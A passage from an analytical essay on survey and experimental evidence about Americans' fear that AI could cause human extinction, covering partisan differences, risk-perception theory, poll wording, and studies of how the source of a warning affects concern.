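If people take their cues from politicians, their concern follows the messages of interested parties, but not mainly those of AI companies. Amodei's and Altman's warnings reached both sides of politics, and Musk, whom many conservatives admire, endorsed Amodei's. Yet conservatives were no more worried about extinction than they had been in 2023.

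The timing fits cue-taking less well. Trump's "hoax" remark came in September 2026, after Pew's interviews. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found in December 2025 that the share of liberals who were extremely or very worried about AI had risen 13 points in two years. On Pew's measure, Republicans' concern began to fall in 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. There were earlier cues, such as Trump's support for the AI industry after he returned to office, but defenders of the theory would have to show that these cues came before the shifts in concern and that liberals and conservatives noticed them.

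### Other reasons for the split

Liberals could have become more worried independently of other groups. Many care strongly about the environment, and data centres use a lot of electricity and water. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from about half in 2025. Pew also found that the share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while Republicans' views hardly changed.

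People who dislike AI for these reasons may also become more likely to expect other harms from it. CBS found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. Some liberals who told YouGov that they feared the end of humanity might therefore have been reacting partly to concerns such as their electricity bills.

Liberals also had a reason to think the same technology had become more dangerous after January 2025, because they did not trust the new administration to control it. They could reach that judgement without hearing any politician discuss AI. Some respondents probably also use polls to express opposition to Trump, whatever they believe about AI.

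It is also possible that few individuals changed their minds, since YouGov interviewed different people in 2023 and 2026. If worried moderates had started to call themselves liberals, or if worried young adults had joined them, the liberal average would have risen without anyone becoming more afraid. Only a survey that followed the same people over time, as Annenberg's did, could rule this out.

The apparent size of the partisan split depends heavily on the question. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. CBS, however, found that views about AI did not closely follow party. For Politico, the London research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity.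 The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% on both the left and the right thought it almost certain. Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 72% on the left and 61% on the right.

A split of this kind has a limited effect on the national figure. If liberals are about a quarter of adults and no other group changed, a 19-point rise among them would lift the national figure by about five points.

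### Dread and unfamiliarity

Explanations based on elite cues and news coverage both attribute fear to the messages people receive. The psychologist Paul Slovic looked instead at the qualities of the hazards themselves. In *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*, he described studies in which people rated dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new they were and whether those exposed could control them.

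Many of these qualities went together, and Slovic reduced them to two main factors, dread risk and unknown risk. Dread risk is high if people feel they can't control a hazard, if it could kill many people at once, and if those who bear the danger are not those who benefit. Unknown risk is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to do harm and poorly understood by science. Dread mattered most, and the more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people judged it to be and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed expected annual deaths much more closely. In one comparison, college students and members of a women's civic organisation ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

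An AI system that escapes human control would score high on nearly everything in Slovic's list. Nobody could easily stop it, it could in theory kill everyone, and a few companies would have collected the profits. It is also new, and even its makers don't fully understand it. Slovic's theory therefore predicts that many people would fear autonomous AI the first time they heard it described, whether by a chief executive, a novelist or a technical report. The theory also helps explain why 86% of people in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

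Slovic also thought that the harm an accident does is a poor guide to how much it frightens people. A train crash may kill many passengers but cause little lasting alarm, because people understand trains. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it did enormous damage to the American nuclear industry because people took it as a sign of worse to come. The break-in at Hugging Face could have the same effect. Here Slovic's theory overlaps with the technical-risk account, since an event can frighten people because it is a real clue to what may happen next.

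The theory is better at explaining why people fear something than why that fear rises and falls. In 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned about extinction, a smaller share than in 2023 or 2026, yet escaped AI was no less dreadful that year. Something else must have changed, such as how often people thought about it.

The evidence is also mixed on whether people less familiar with AI are more concerned about it. In late 2024, 36% of respondents overall were concerned about extinction, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 50% of those who claimed such knowledge were very concerned about AI, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. But Annenberg found in the summer that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users.

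These results may not conflict. People who use AI a lot could find it helpful now and for that reason think it might become too powerful. Age also complicates the comparison, because young adults use AI more and, in April 2023, were twice as likely as people over 65 to be concerned about extinction. Slovic's second factor concerns how well anyone understands a hazard, not how much a particular person has read about it. An engineer who knows exactly how a model works may still not know what its successor will do.

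### Other countries

In 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or excited about AI. About half of Americans were mainly concerned, and so were about half of the people in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, none of which has a leading developer of AI models. In South Korea, which makes many of the world's memory chips and has AI companies of its own, only 16% were mainly concerned. These results don't fit the idea that AI companies create the fear, because concern should then be strongest where those companies are most prominent.

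China has some of the strongest AI companies outside the United States, and its people are among the most optimistic about the technology. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's 2025 AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos interviewed people online, so its Chinese sample was probably richer and more urban than the country as a whole.

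The interest account may explain opinion in China, where companies and the government arguably both have an interest in keeping the public calm, but it doesn't explain why Italians are as worried as Americans. The technical-risk account doesn't explain the differences between countries either, because Koreans and Italians can read the same technical reports yet feel very differently about AI. Differences this large suggest that economic hopes, trust in government, or culture matter a good deal to general feelings about AI.

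General feelings about AI are a poor measure of the fear that machines will escape control. YouGov asked people in several western countries to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9–16% chose robots or AI, depending on the country, while 53–65% chose nuclear war. YouGov also found that people in English-speaking countries were more negative about AI than western Europeans. Exposure to warnings from American executives and newspapers might explain this difference, but so might other things that English-speaking countries have in common.

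### How wording and pollsters' aims affect the answers

The share of people who seem to fear extinction from AI can fall almost anywhere between a tenth and three quarters, depending on the question.

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, August 2023, in WIOD | AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | 75% of Democrats, 78% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
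| Politico, September 2026, in Common Dreams | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| YouGov, April 2026 | They are concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | 45% |
| ABC and others, October 2026, in The Pulse of NH | There is a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% of voters |
| YouGov, several countries | AI or robots are among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 9–16% |

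The 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September does not show that the incidents and warnings raised concern by that much, because the questions differed. Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is a much weaker phrase than YouGov's "will cause the end", and it is easier to agree with. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 18% chose, while almost everyone gave Quinnipiac's interviewers an answer. Leaving out YouGov's unsure respondents raises its 45% to 55%, so that option accounts for over a third of the gap.

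The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. A person may be concerned about extinction because she thinks it is likely, or because it would be terrible even if it is very unlikely. That would explain why 45% were concerned about it in April but only 27% of voters called it likely a few weeks later.

Critics of YouGov's first poll in April 2023 objected that the questions before the one about extinction, including one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", had primed people to worry. YouGov ran a second poll the same month that moved the question about a pause to after the one about extinction, let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, and asked about eight other threats. As in the first poll, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change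 (52%), and ahead of an act of God (42%). A quarter were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, which suggests that being "somewhat concerned" may indicate only mild worry.

The second poll also tested three ways of asking about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% with a plain question, 61% when the question described the technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also gave their critics' arguments. These differences are small, so a loaded introduction doesn't always change the result much. Asking people to rank a danger instead of rating their concern about it can change the result far more.

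Campaign groups also pay for polls. The Future of Life Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults. The report covers AI's benefits and risks first, then who should govern it, and later people's overall position. If the interviewers followed that order, they reminded respondents of the risks before asking for their overall position. The sample was a reasonable size and the answers may well be accurate, but a campaign that disliked its results could have withheld them without outsiders knowing.

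News outlets make similar choices when they report anyone's polls. The left-wing outlet Common Dreams said in its headline on the Politico survey that 63% of Americans feared AI could end humanity, though two fifths of those people had chosen "moderate risk". The Blaze, a right-wing outlet, emphasised how closely the two political sides agreed. Android Central (2025) said in its headline on a Yahoo/YouGov poll that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, although 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence.

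In the CBS poll of 2,051 Americans, most said the United States must develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop its development completely. An AI company or chip maker could accurately quote those two answers as evidence of public support for AI, while a campaign group could accurately quote the same people's answers about rogue models as evidence of concern.

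## What experiments on warnings and their sources show

A poll showing that the people who trust Altman are the most afraid of AI couldn't show that he frightened them, because they might have been afraid already and liked him for agreeing with them. A researcher can avoid this problem by choosing at random who reads a warning from Altman. In a large sample, readers and non-readers will be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so any later difference in their concern probably comes from the warning.

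Researchers can test whether the source of a warning matters by attributing the same words to different people, and whether the content matters by changing the words but keeping the source. If they change both at once, it is hard to tell which one affected readers. For example, the reading test in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* included passages by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and by the less eminent Leopold Aschenbrenner. If Russell's passage had persuaded more people, the reason could have been either his reputation or his argument.

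### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments testing the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi ran them between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for online studies, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

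Participants were randomly assigned to read five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about AI's benefits, or none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

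The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and 0.25 points in the June one. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the June rise could be due to chance. These ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms. Participants consistently thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

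One result did favour the distraction argument. In the May experiment, people who saw existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed significance. In June, with a larger sample, the same rating was 0.11 points higher, and the published figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

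This is strong evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care much less about bias or lost jobs. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

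Participants can give every risk a high rating, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time for debate, so editors and legislators could neglect present harms even if the public worried about them as much as ever. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so their results can't show the effect of months of such headlines. They also didn't vary who gave the warnings.

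### Worry without action

People who become more worried about extinction may still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, and existential risk performed worst of the themes. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see how extinction relates to their own lives. The lead authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI.

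A British trial had a similar result, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harms scored 100 on the group's index, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14. The essay's author wants campaigners to start with other harms, so he has a reason to emphasise this result.

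If these findings hold up, warning about extinction is a poor way to get people to demand new laws, whether the warning comes from campaigners or from a company that wants rules against its rivals. Such warnings might suit a company that wants publicity without strict regulation, which is close to what Kokotajlo accuses the companies of.

### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face story

Few researchers have tested the executives' warnings themselves. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes one attempt by Engagious, a firm that tests messages for political and business clients. Engagious ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, participants continuously adjust a dial to show how they feel about what they hear. Engagious has run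 its tests online since 2020.

The script began with current problems such as job losses and data centres, moved on to catastrophic risks, and ended with proposals such as government testing and a "kill switch". The July version used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced these warnings with the story of the break-in at Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect".

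That is some evidence for the technical-risk account, since a description of what AI agents had done seems to have worked better than statements by people who sell AI. But Engagious didn't randomly assign people to the two scripts, and between rounds it also dropped an argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted in the script that the risks sounded like science fiction. The summary gives no ratings or number of participants, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or how much of it came from the Hugging Face story.

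The summary doesn't name whoever commissioned the tests, either, but Engagious was looking for the most persuasive case for regulation. It also tested an opposing, optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of that script's claims about health, food and the economy. Engagious itself calls the script's arguments weak, and a client who wanted regulation would have had little reason to strengthen them.

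Most participants had not heard of the break-in before their session. If other Americans were equally unaware of it in mid-August, the break-in can't have changed national opinion much by then. Some people may have learned of it only when executives and newspapers discussed it in September.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares report a survey of the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after the event.

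Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Most people didn't change their answers, but 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them. The people who knew least about the subject changed their answers most.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
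|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | –4 points |

The experts' decline came from only two people. The pattern among the others could have arisen because newcomers were hearing good arguments for the first time or because they were easier to persuade.

Kestin and Soares had no control group, so they can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of sitting among people who seemed to agree with them. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because they weren't convinced. The audience was also unusual, since 93% agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. Soares has an interest in showing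 that his talks work. The survey makes it plausible that an hour of argument can worry some people who came to hear it, but it provides little evidence about people who would never attend.

### The same message from different people

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports one of the few AI experiments that varied the messenger. The 2,142 American participants were randomly assigned to read that AI saves energy, that it uses a great deal of energy, or nothing. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist.

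The negative text lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on the environment by 28.4 points on a scale from –100 to 100 when it came from a scientist, and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The positive text raised them by 20.4 and 20.7 points, respectively. The source made a clear difference to only one of the many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

In this experiment, the warning's content mattered far more than its source, as the technical-risk account predicts. But neither messenger had money at stake, and the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so anyone who trusted scientists had reason to believe both. A chief executive and an independent critic would contrast much more sharply.

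The negative text was about energy, but it also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by about 10 points. This supports the idea that some liberals who told pollsters they feared extinction were partly reacting to data centres.

An experiment in China did include companies. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how 635 adults spent 40 seconds looking at a mock post on the social network Weibo about an AI risk, then reported how much they feared AI. The post came from an AI, scientists, a government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science commentator. The published dataset has no accompanying results. With about 106 people for each source, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

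A source can also matter to some people without making much difference on average. Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, ran an experiment with 2,049 people on labels that marked information as false. The labels came from a social media platform, its users, fact checkers or an AI, and all of them reduced trust in the information. The AI's label worked best among people who distrusted news organisations, but no better than the others among people with high trust in the news. Labels on false stories are very different from warnings about autonomous AI, but experiments on AI risk should also record whom people trusted beforehand.

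Asking people directly whom they trust is less useful, because they may still be influenced by a speaker they say they distrust. In a survey from the Future of Life Institute (2025), the trusted sources of guidance on AI safety included university researchers and international bodies, and one in five adults trusted nobody.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, instead showed almost 6,200 Americans quotations about AI without the speakers' names. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI's builders to exercise moral judgement, while 32% agreed with Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation and not something to fear. The pope's popularity can't explain this result, because nobody knew the words were his. The survey had no second group that saw the names, so it couldn't measure how much they would have changed agreement. The quotation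 from Altman was about scientific progress, so the survey didn't test reactions to his warnings.

### Revealing a financial interest

Critics of Amodei and Altman often assume that people would discount their warnings if they knew how much money was involved. Polls suggest that people dislike AI money in politics. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that about three quarters of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate with funding from AI companies' political committees. However, a group that campaigns for AI regulation helped run the poll. What voters say about hypothetical candidates is also a poor guide to how they react to a warning.

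Medicine offers better evidence. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the US National Institutes of Health or no funder. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when the named funder was a company as when it was the government. They discounted company-funded trials whether the trials were rigorous or weak.

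If doctors discount good evidence because of who paid for it, the public might do the same with a technical report from OpenAI. But doctors know that a drug company wants its drug to look good, while Altman's interests are open to more than one reading. Someone who learns that his company plans to sell shares might decide that he is exaggerating to impress investors, or might see his warning as an admission against his own interest and believe it more. The medical study therefore doesn't show whether disclosure would make his warning more or less frightening.

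### The missing experiment

A direct test would show people the same warning, attributed to a randomly chosen source, with or without a sentence about what that source has to gain. Researchers could do this without inventing quotations, because Altman, Hinton and Bengio all signed the same 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Altman could represent companies, Hinton former company employees, and Bengio universities. Researchers could add a government tester only if one agreed to sign the same statement.

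Half the people who read Altman's warning would also learn that his company sells AI and hopes to go public. Half of Bengio's readers would learn that his nonprofit depends on donors who worry about AI, and half of Hinton's readers would learn that he no longer works for Google. Another group would read a factual account of the Hugging Face break-in without a warning, which would properly test the substitution that Engagious made. A control group would read about something else. Everyone would then say how worried they were about AI systems escaping human control.

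The researchers should repeat their questions after about four weeks, because people can remember a claim after they forget who made it. In a 1951 experiment cited in *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people the same articles, attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trustworthy sources changed more minds at first, but the difference had disappeared a month later. Psychologists call a delayed rise in a distrusted source's influence the sleeper effect, and later studies have found it only under certain conditions.

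These invented figures show why the delay matters.

| What people read | Worried immediately | Worried four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated article | 40% | 40% |
| Altman's warning | 50% | 46% |
| Altman's warning and his stake | 43% | 46% |
| The Hugging Face story | 52% | 50% |

Disclosure cuts the warning's effect from ten points to three in the first answers, but four weeks later the effect is six points with or without disclosure. Disclosure would therefore have given the public no lasting protection against an interested party, which a researcher who stopped after the first answers would miss.

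Researchers can follow up with participants weeks after an experiment. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned workers to a human or algorithmic manager. Weeks later, they surveyed more than 1,500 of the workers about the use of AI in government. Working for an algorithm had little effect on their views, but factual information changed them significantly.

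The AI experiment would need to be much larger. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group at the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. They would have to recruit about 18,000 people to fill eight groups if 30% dropped out before the follow-up. They would need thousands more to test reassurance in the same way, for example by asking Huang and a sceptical academic with no AI investments to sign an identical sentence saying that fears of losing control are exaggerated.
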